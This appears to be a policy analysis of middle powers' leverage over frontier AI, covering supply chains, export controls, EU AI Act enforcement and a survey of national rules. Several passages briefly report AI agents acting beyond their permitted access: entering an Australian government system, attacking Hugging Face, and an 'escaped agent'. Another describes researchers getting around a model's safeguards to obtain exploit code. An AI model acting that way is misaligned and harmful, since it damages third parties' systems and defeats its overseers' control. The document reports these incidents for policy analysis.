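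### China's proposals and what China would gain

China presents itself as the defender of universal membership. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. The initiative supports an institution within the UN framework and opposes exclusive groups. China also sponsored a resolution on capacity-building, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in 2024. These positions suit many governments that put capacity-building first.

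In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, when China hosted its annual AI conference in the city. Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for innovation and cooperation. At the conference, China's planning agency published an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

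Critics, most of them in the United States and allied countries, think the organisation would mainly benefit its host, China, which could influence the agenda, the staff and the technical work. Members that trained their officials on Chinese models and bought Chinese infrastructure would become China's customers as well as its partners. Critics also fear that China's emphasis on sovereignty would protect governments that use AI for censorship and surveillance. Evaluation could also give China influence, because whoever runs the common tests has some power over what counts as a safe model. At an ITU summit in July, a Chinese state research institute launched an initiative to pool methods and resources for testing models.

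These are reasons to examine the organisation's voting rules, budget and testing methods, but they do not prove that its members would be worse off. A country with few data centres may reasonably accept Chinese help if nobody else offers it. The United States seeks similar advantages from its own partnerships. In June, 34 other countries joined it in a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI at a meeting of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. Although China talks about universality, its organisation began with fewer members than signed that statement.

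### Who counts as a middle power

Critics in the Global South also question the term "middle power". In a speech at Davos, Mark Carney called on middle powers to act. Thaís Dória and Gustavo de Carvalho object in *Whose Middle Power Moment?* (2026), published by the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), that he didn't make clear whether he meant only the usual Western group or also countries such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, which have had a very different relationship with the existing international order.

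Dória and de Carvalho argue that the usual category misses much of these countries' influence, including their strategic minerals, recent G20 presidencies and ability to promote new norms from outside Western alliances. Latin American writers on autonomy, the 1955 Bandung conference of Asian and African states and the Non-Aligned Movement also developed ideas similar to Carney's about flexible coalitions long before he did.

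The study warns of "partnerships of misrecognition", in which governments use the same words but expect different things. In AI, for example, a Canadian minister might use "sovereignty" to mean less dependence on American cloud companies, while an Indonesian minister might mean freedom to pursue an industrial policy without Western conditions. They could sign the same declaration but disagree as soon as it required money or a law. The study finds that cooperation among Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia is strongest on particular issues, such as climate finance and critical minerals, but does not list AI among them.

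The membership of earlier AI initiatives supports the complaint about exclusion. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. The choice of initiatives sharpens the contrast somewhat, because one was a G7 statement that only G7 members could join. The count also predates the New Delhi Declaration, which had far more signatories. But its signatories agreed to little, and the published lists for the more detailed Paris declaration include only one African government, Sierra Leone's, and none from Latin America.

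### Replies from supporters of a coalition

Supporters of a middle-power coalition answer that a club can begin work that larger bodies later adopt. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, agreed principles on AI in May 2019, and the G20 adopted principles drawn from them the following month, with the support of China, India and Brazil. The International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, grew out of the first AI summit, in Britain, and the UN later gave its Scientific Panel a similar task. Participants in the Brookings forum saw the two groups' reports converging on risks such as biological weapons and job losses.

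Both examples involve general principles or scientific evidence, which a government can accept without giving up much. A larger body would be less likely to adopt mandatory tests or access for inspectors, especially if the countries that joined late could not change them. A coalition that wants the UN to adopt its work would benefit from including African, Asian and Latin American governments while the text is still a draft.

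Coalition supporters object to leaving the matter to Washington and Beijing because two governments that negotiate alone will protect their own interests first. The September statements contain no promise to warn a third country, even though OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government system in June. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, the superpowers could also limit everyone else's research while keeping a veto over changes to their own obligations. A bilateral arrangement also depends on relations between the two governments, as the two-year break in their AI safety talks showed.

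Scher and colleagues could reply that an unfair agreement which prevents a catastrophe is better than a fair one that the main developers ignore. This reply is strong if the danger is as great as they believe and the superpowers would keep their word. It is weaker for the arrangements that exist now, which prevent nothing by themselves. Middle powers could reasonably ask for incident warnings that concern their own networks. Providing them would put little burden on the United States and China and would not slow either of them down.

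## How much leverage middle powers have over frontier AI

Washington and Beijing can turn down even a request that is easy to meet if refusing has no consequences for them. Supporters of a middle-power coalition think its members could attach serious consequences to refusing, but those who think middle powers should first secure access to frontier AI mostly doubt it.

Leverage is the ability to change what another actor does by harming it or withholding a benefit from it. An asset provides leverage only if the target would find it hard to replace, the owner can withhold it without too much harm to itself, and the target cannot do the owner greater harm in return. The demand must also be important enough to make the threat believable. For example, few people would believe a threat to stop the world's chip production over a form for reporting incidents.

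### Lithography, optics, memory and materials

According to Chatham House, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML sold 44 of the machines in 2024, at an average of almost €190 million each, and a competitor would need many years to develop one. Germany has a similar position one step earlier in the supply chain, because the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for all of them. But Zeiss makes those mirrors only for ASML, so withholding them would damage a Dutch company first.

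The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but it does not fully control the machines. ASML develops and makes the machines' light sources largely in San Diego. Brookings notes that the US Commerce Department can also restrict some foreign-made equipment under its "foreign direct product" rules. In December 2024 the department exempted Dutch and Japanese equipment from a new version of these rules because both countries had their own restrictions on sales to China, but it could end the exemption.

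So far the Netherlands has used its position to support American policy. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019. The government added licensing requirements for older machines in 2023 and 2024, after pressure from Washington.

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. This memory sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. If South Korea banned exports, the American company Micron, which makes most of the rest, could not quickly replace the lost supply. But a ban would be very expensive for South Korea, because chips brought in about a quarter of its export income that year. Both Korean companies also run large factories in China with American equipment, and since the start of 2026 they have needed annual American approval to supply those factories.

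Japanese companies supply nearly all the photoresists, or light-sensitive coatings, that chipmakers use with EUV machines. Japan earns much less from these than South Korea earns from memory chips, so it would lose less by withholding them. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean firms found other suppliers or began production at home, and Japan lifted the measures in 2023. Buyers who have been threatened once have a reason to find replacements, so a second threat may be weaker.

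### Sites, markets, researchers and testers

Sites and electricity for data centres are easier to replace, because a developer that cannot build in Norway or Canada can try Texas or the Gulf. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for about 45 percent of data centres' electricity use in 2024, China for 25 percent and Europe for 15 percent.

A country therefore does better to offer a site for a data centre than to threaten to withhold one. The United Arab Emirates used its energy, capital and geopolitical position to negotiate access to advanced models, according to Chatham House. Once a data centre is running, the host country gains some power, because the owner cannot move the building and the host can cut off the electricity. But the host cannot keep the models, and its own companies may depend on the same servers.

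The EU has about 450 million people, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature there in 2025. A developer could not easily replace a rich market of that size. Brookings accepts that access to it has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies. Excluding the best models would hurt European businesses whose competitors still had them, but the EU can attach conditions to entry that burden European users little, such as a required safety report. Smaller markets have much less leverage. A developer might leave Kenya altogether rather than meet a condition that only Kenya imposed.

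Middle powers' influence over a company is also limited when the company's own government gives it an order. After the American tariffs of April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European operations. A court case may delay such an order, but Microsoft would have to obey if it lost.

Middle powers train many of the researchers who work for frontier developers, but they cannot easily control where those researchers work. A democracy that barred its scientists from working for American companies would face legal challenges and probably lose many of those scientists for good. It could more easily block the sale of a company. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

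Another weakness is that government testing expertise depends on the developers' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best example. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the institute has greater overall capacity than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

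Britain's AI Security Institute credits its evaluations partly to "in-depth model access" from Anthropic and OpenAI, including private tools and details of safeguards. Without that access, it could test only what any customer can use. If Britain stopped testing, the developers would lose useful advice but could turn to the institute's American counterpart or private evaluators.

### A Dutch restriction, month by month

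Suppose the Netherlands demanded guaranteed European access to frontier models, and stopped licensing new EUV machines and the servicing of existing ones until Washington agreed. The analysis below explores this hypothetical case and is not a forecast.

If ASML's exports were blocked, American AI developers would notice almost nothing in the first month. Most of the machines that print their processors are in Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC manufactures Nvidia's designs, and they would keep running on local stocks of spare parts. ASML would be hurt first, because it could not deliver finished machines or collect payment for them. Its suppliers around Eindhoven and in Germany would be hurt soon after.

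Washington could respond within days by blocking shipments of light sources from San Diego, raising tariffs or cutting off Dutch users' access to American models. The Netherlands also flies American fighter aircraft and relies on the United States for much of its defence.

From about the second month to the sixth, the servicing ban would begin to affect chipmakers, because EUV machines need regular replacement parts and specialist engineers. Chipmakers would have to strip some machines for parts to keep others running. Taiwan and South Korea, whose cooperation a coalition would need, would bear most of the industrial losses. TSMC would probably reserve its remaining capacity for the customers that pay most, including Nvidia, so makers of phones and computers might run short first. Turning a blank wafer into a finished AI processor takes several months, so deliveries to American data centres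 might not fall much until around the sixth month.

A ban on new sales alone would work much more slowly. Chipmakers need months to install and test a machine, so their output might not fall noticeably below plan until the second year, and developers would still have every processor they already owned. By then the US government would probably be paying for a domestic replacement. China, which already does without EUV machines, would gain ground on the United States, and that prospect would give Washington another reason to end the ban through pressure rather than concessions.

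So the Dutch government might have to endure half a year of losses before its intended target felt much effect. Its experience with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, is discouraging. On 30 September 2025 the government gave itself the power to block major decisions at the company. Within days, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

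### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States can use its own leverage much faster, as it showed in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

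Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

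The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over foreign organisations' access to Mythos 5. SC Magazine UK reported that Fable 5 returned after nationality checks were introduced, but Anthropic's account does not mention any.

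Anthropic also promised designated US government agencies expanded early access to its most capable models, quick warnings of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint testing. The signatories of the September Call later asked companies for something similar, but unlike the US government, they lack the power to lawfully stop the product. Some of Anthropic's promises, however, continued nearly two years of existing cooperation.

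Foreign users had no such power. Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models. The European Commission said that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). The Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Austria went further and urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026).

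The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some European researchers wanted large joint investments in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Anthropic's account says the restrictions ended after a technical fix and talks with its government, and does not mention European protests.

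Access to American models gives Washington strong but imperfect leverage by the three tests. Most users could switch to another model, but those who needed Mythos 5's cyber abilities had no equivalent. The order immediately hurt Anthropic and its American customers as well as foreigners, so Washington could not repeat such orders often without harming its own industry. No ally retaliated, but Washington had asked nothing of its allies, so the episode does not show whether it could make them change their laws by cutting off their access.

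### Allied access to models with strong cyber abilities

Before the June order, access depended largely on the companies. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organisations, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Winter-Levy and colleagues recount that it extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries in early June, less than two weeks before the order. Some early users, such as the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, kept the preview throughout. OpenAI had agreed to give its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the European Commission. But in late June it limited its newer GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

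Governments tried to agree on a more predictable system. At the G7 summit in Évian, days after the order, leaders considered a "trusted partners" route to American models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported supporters' argument that allies with these models could build better defences against China and other rivals. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* found that the meeting produced nothing conclusive and that the leaders did not discuss the order itself.

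Under the president's June executive order on testing, American agencies get the first look at models above a classified threshold. RUSI also points out that, because the threshold is classified, other governments cannot tell which models they will have to wait for.

The EU's experience shows how far an ally's access to frontier models can lag. The June order ended the offer of Mythos to the EU within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not have.

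Britain had better access but could not rely on it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened with a major model before, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. Later that month the White House wanted American agencies to review both companies' new models before the institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

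The Trump administration then dropped its request that developers withhold unreleased models from the institute, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that pre-release testing would continue, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

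Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had warned in September that any British AI strategy relying on the AI Security Institute for more than two years was "unserious". The reversal suggests he was too pessimistic, at least in the short term. Britain's skill may have made cooperation attractive to Washington and the companies. But Britain regained its access because Washington allowed it, and no public report indicates that Britain had threatened to withhold anything.

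### Trade pressure on digital rules

Washington has also used trade pressure to oppose other countries' digital rules. Canada was due to start collecting a 3 percent tax on large digital companies' Canadian revenue on 30 June 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and two days later Canada dropped the tax to restart them. The United States still raised its tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 percent on 1 August, and Trump ended the talks again in October over a television advertisement.

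South Korea made a more limited concession. In a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, it promised that its rules on online platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies. Its AI law still took effect in January 2026, though the government postponed fines for at least a year.

The EU mostly held firm on enforcement. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump then threatened a trade investigation. In December it fined the social network X €120 million under its law on online platforms. The US trade representative then threatened restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral AI among others, and the State Department barred a former EU commissioner and four other Europeans from the United States. The Commission did not withdraw either fine in response.

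In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act. Both the US government and many European companies wanted lighter rules, so the proposal is weak evidence that American pressure worked.

A government can hold firm in trade negotiations and still face consequences later. Britain kept its 2 percent digital services tax in a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. That December, the United States suspended a technology partnership between the two countries, and the tax was one of several reasons, according to press reports.

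Exposure to the American market probably explains part of the difference. In 2024 the United States bought about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports and about a fifth of the EU's exports outside the bloc. But these disputes were about taxes, competition and online content. None of the rules could have kept a frontier model off the market for failing a safety test, and Washington might fight harder against a rule that could.

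### Which assets pass the tests

Against the United States, no asset passes all three tests for a country acting alone.

| Asset | Hard to replace? | Can the owner afford to withhold it? | Can the owner withstand retaliation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | Yes | For some months | Not alone | Passes only jointly |
| German optics | Yes | Yes, though ASML suffers first | Not alone | Passes only jointly |
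| Korean memory | Yes, for a few years | Only briefly | Not alone | Passes only jointly |
| Japanese materials | Yes, for a few years | Yes | Not alone | Passes only jointly |
| Large markets | The EU's is | Conditions yes, exclusion no | The EU has so far | Passes only jointly |
| Sites and energy | No | Yes | Partly | Fails |
| Researchers | Yes | No | No | Fails |
| Testing expertise | Partly | Yes | No | Fails |

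Joint action would mainly help protect middle powers against retaliation. The United States can punish the Netherlands with little harm to itself, but punishing the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea together would put its own supply of chipmaking machines and memory chips at risk. The countries acting together could also compensate whichever of them lost most. Taiwan would have to agree, because its factories would suffer early, but it is unlikely to do so because it depends on American military support. Japan and South Korea host American troops and would hesitate for similar reasons.

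No such group has tried to use chips as joint leverage, so the result for chips is a judgement about what could work. Brookings advises against trying. The EU has a better record of using its market as leverage, because its 27 countries already act through one regulator and have kept enforcing their rules under pressure. A 2023 law also lets the EU respond to economic coercion by restricting trade in services and some intellectual property rights, if a qualified majority of members agrees that coercion has occurred.

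Sites, researchers and testing expertise still give a government something to bargain with. Britain's testers and the Emirates' electricity have both helped secure access to models. A joint position in the chip supply chain might make Washington more reluctant to cut its allies off again. It is much less likely to make the United States stop training a model, because Washington would regard stopping as a far greater loss than a few months of disrupted chip supplies.

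## Whether national rules reach developers abroad

Few middle powers can credibly threaten a frontier developer's chip supply, but all of them can pass laws that set conditions for selling a finished model in their markets. A government can do this even though it cannot inspect a training run in California. The conditions give it some control over the model only if it can enforce them and the developer responds by changing the model, not just the paperwork for that market.

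### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

In June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched for rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU. They chose middle powers from nine regions, limited by the languages the team could work in. The sample was not random, so the percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions, not middle powers in general.

The team found 101 primary texts, including statutes, official guidance, national strategies and bills, that deal with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They sorted the provisions into four areas, from assessing a model's risks to reporting the harm it has caused.

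| Area | What counts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | A duty to assess risks to a whole sector or to society | Under a quarter of provisions send the result to a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | A duty to measure what a model does or check claims about it | 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | A ban on a use, capability or outcome, or a duty to watch for serious incidents | 56 percent of 127 prohibitions don't say who would notice a breach |
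| Serious incident reporting | A duty to notify someone after serious harm | 3 of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence |

Most earlier surveys list the AI policies a country has, so a country without a particular duty looks the same as one that nobody checked. Schwab and colleagues recorded the absence of a rule as a finding, but only after a researcher had searched every type of source for that country and an outside expert had reviewed the results without pointing to another text. If the search was incomplete, they marked the area "coverage uncertain". The final dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. The absences are harder to verify than the provisions, which anyone can read, and a better search could still overturn them.

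Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, though the paper's conclusion gives the number as fifteen. Chile is among the sixteen only because of a bill that has not passed, and Germany only because EU law applies there. 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and more than half of those are from the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

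Eleven jurisdictions nominally cover all four areas, counting France and Germany through EU law. Only the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in each area. Twelve of the United Kingdom's 44 provisions are binding, but these come from laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Most of the rules apply to organisations that use AI, such as banks, platforms and public agencies, which is roughly where Leicht wanted middle powers to concentrate. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

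### South Korea and Japan

South Korea comes closest to being an exception. Its AI framework act and a decree of January 2026 require companies to assess and manage the risks of high-performance models. The decree covers a model only if it took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, is state of the art and meets a test of how severe its effects could be. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, so a developer that used 3 × 10^25 would face the EU's strictest duties, but the Korean decree would not cover its model.

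The paper's detailed findings contradict its abstract on whether South Korea also requires evaluation. The findings list Article 30 of the Korean act as a binding evaluation duty that applies to the company that built the model. Under Article 30, companies should try to obtain certification before they provide high-impact AI. A company could arguably comply without its model passing any test, so the abstract is closer to the law's practical effect.

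Neither Korean text creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The country's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines from its financial regulator, which asks financial companies to immediately report any AI incident that could become a systemic risk. The guidelines don't apply to developers. A draft rule for the largest models, which was out for consultation in the summer, may fill part of this gap.

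Japan has no binding law in any of the four areas, but its government sets conditions for the AI it buys. A June 2026 guideline tells ministries to check generative AI before they put it into service and again after a major update. Suppliers have to meet the conditions to win government contracts, but they can sell the same product to private customers without meeting them.

A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". An expert on Chile said that chatbots on commercial websites there had begun to identify themselves as AI after a consumer agency merely recommended it. Reading the texts alone would miss both effects, as well as cases where nobody enforces a strict law. Schwab and colleagues did not observe whether companies file reports or whether authorities act on them. They interviewed experts for only three countries and relied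 on written reviews for the rest.

The method has other limits. The researchers left out defence, national security and companies' voluntary commitments. They built their four areas partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. They also stopped collecting data on 30 July, three days before the EU gained the power to enforce its rules on developers.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

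The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to companies that build products on it, though the Act exempts some open-source models from these two duties.

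The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model itself, for example after an alert that a majority of its independent scientific panel has approved, as Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. Under Article 55, providers of these models must:

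- evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. For example, a company that follows the safety chapter must send its first report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days if the incident is a serious cybersecurity breach.

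The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits only its signatories. Other companies must still obey the AI Act but can demonstrate compliance in other ways. Following the code helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not create a legal presumption of it. Only an official European standard can do that, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The Commission once had the power to make a code generally valid across the EU, which could have extended it to non-signatories such as Meta, but a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, removed that power.

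The Omnibus also postponed other parts of the Act but kept the timetable for general-purpose models. 高 (2026) sets out the dates in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

| Part of the AI Act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Apply since 2 August 2025 |
| Powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
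| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Apply since 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

### The first attempts at enforcement

The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, and describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

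The first difficult case is the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, along with similar incidents at Anthropic. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post. Both companies later gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

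Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

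The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers the tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The answer may depend on whether each model was already on sale in the EU at the time. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which may help the Commission, although the Act's drafters seem to have had planned trials in mind, not an escaped agent.

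If the lawyers are right, the strictest law in any middle power does not apply at the stage when these agents caused damage. A developer could also largely avoid the Act by keeping a dangerous model for internal use or selling it only outside Europe.

The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. The Office can hire outside evaluators, and already has a contract with the American organisation METR to help assess loss-of-control risks.

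### The dispute over the Brussels effect

Even a law that applies only in Europe could protect people elsewhere. EU rules can spread abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". One of Bradford's conditions for this effect is that a company cannot easily make one product for Europe and another for the rest of the world.

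J. Christoph argues in an April 2026 article, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, that AI usually does not meet this condition. The GDPR made companies rebuild the systems in which they stored and processed data, and running a second system with weaker protections was rarely worthwhile. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that accompany it.

For example, suppose a developer sells the same model to two hospital software companies, one in Munich and one in Nairobi. The AI Act requires the developer to tell the Munich company about the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer could send the Nairobi company the same file at almost no cost, but Kenyan law does not require this, and the developer may not want to list weaknesses that a customer could later cite in court. If it doesn't share the file, hospitals using the Nairobi company's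 software would know less about the model's faults than those using the Munich company's.

M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025, arguing that the code sets a global minimum for the companies that sign it. Iradukunda reasons that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much.

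The duty to reduce systemic risk can benefit countries that have not passed such a law themselves, such as Kenya. Suppose the developer's tests show that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, so it removes the relevant material from the training data and trains the model again. The Nairobi company gets the safer model too, because keeping the original for Kenya would mean maintaining a second product with little commercial value.

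The developer could instead leave the model as it is and add a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A filter is separate software, so the company can apply it to some customers and not to others. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not check users' nationality in June, but a rule about sales in Europe would require it to check only their location.

The two arguments therefore conflict less than they seem. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception, if reducing their risks means changing the model and if the EU sets its requirements early enough. Companies that have to guess what the EU will require will build separate compliance systems for each market, which will be expensive to unify later. The EU's influence abroad is likely to be strongest over changes made during training and weakest over documents and incident reports.

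A developer can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation.

There is little direct evidence of a Brussels effect so far. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety work matched the EU code. But OpenAI had a safety framework before the code existed, and California now requires one too. Better evidence would be a developer changing a model worldwide because the AI Office objected to it. Switzerland is nevertheless relying on such an effect. An expert who reviewed the country's entry in the study attributed its lack of AI rules to confidence that the EU's rules would reach far enough.

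### What a country can change by itself

Schwab and colleagues conclude that individual countries could close many of the gaps without waiting for an international agreement. They present this as a policy judgement, not a finding.

Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to start. A workable duty specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and the penalty for failing to report. Kenya's national strategy promises a reporting channel, and a bill before its parliament would put duties on AI providers. Kenya already regulates banks and telecommunications companies, so it could begin with those that use foreign models. They would report failures in their own services but could not report incidents inside a foreign developer's laboratory.

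A Kenyan law could require the developer to report such incidents too, but a company with no office or assets in the country might ignore a fine. To get around this, Iradukunda suggests that a government could record incidents using the EU code's harm categories and share them with the AI Office, which can demand information from the developer. The government would then depend on the AI Office to act on its reports.

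Each country can also set its own definitions. Most of the definitions in the study describe what a model produces, such as text or images, and include little about how capable it is. A legislature could adopt the EU's or South Korea's computing threshold, so developers would know which models the law covered. If each country chose its own threshold, developers would face twenty different tests.

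Giving evaluation bodies legal powers is harder. Eleven jurisdictions have such a body, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Parliament could let Britain's AI Security Institute demand access to a model before it is sold in Britain and delay the sale if the model fails its tests. But the institute now depends on the companies' cooperation and the US government's tolerance, and it might then lose both. The United States has already used trade pressure against digital rules that imposed less on its companies. The EU can risk such pressure more easily than Britain can, and Britain more easily than Kenya.

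Closing other gaps would require several governments to cooperate. No jurisdiction in the study has a body that combines incident reports from different developers. If a fault in one model harmed a few people in each of ten countries, each regulator might treat its own cases as isolated. Countries would have to use compatible reporting forms and share the results to see the pattern.

A middle power can inspect a model during training only with the consent of the developer or of the government of the country where the developer works. For most frontier models, that country is the United States or China. A middle power can bar a trained model from its market, but doing so would not have protected Australia's health database from OpenAI's agent in June.

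## What a sceptical government does to declarations and treaties

The damage that a sceptical government can do to an agreement on frontier AI depends largely on how the negotiators take decisions.

### The law of the least ambitious programme

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal, studying fisheries talks in the north-east Atlantic, described what is now called the "law of the least ambitious programme". If an arrangement needs the consent of every significant party, and the parties judge it only on its own merits, they will adopt nothing that goes further than the least enthusiastic party accepts.

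Suppose nine states are negotiating rules for testing frontier models, and a text's strictness can range from 0 to 10. The states prefer 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 2, and each rejects anything stricter than its preference. A consensus rule yields 2, because the last state objects to anything higher. A majority vote yields 7, which five of the nine accept. Drafters can set an opt-in text at any level, and seven states would sign one set at 6.

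If the state at 2 hosts 70 percent of frontier development, the opt-in text covers at most 30 percent. The majority vote covers no more than that unless the result binds the states that voted against it, and General Assembly resolutions mostly don't. Consensus covers all frontier development, but with a rule that requires very little.

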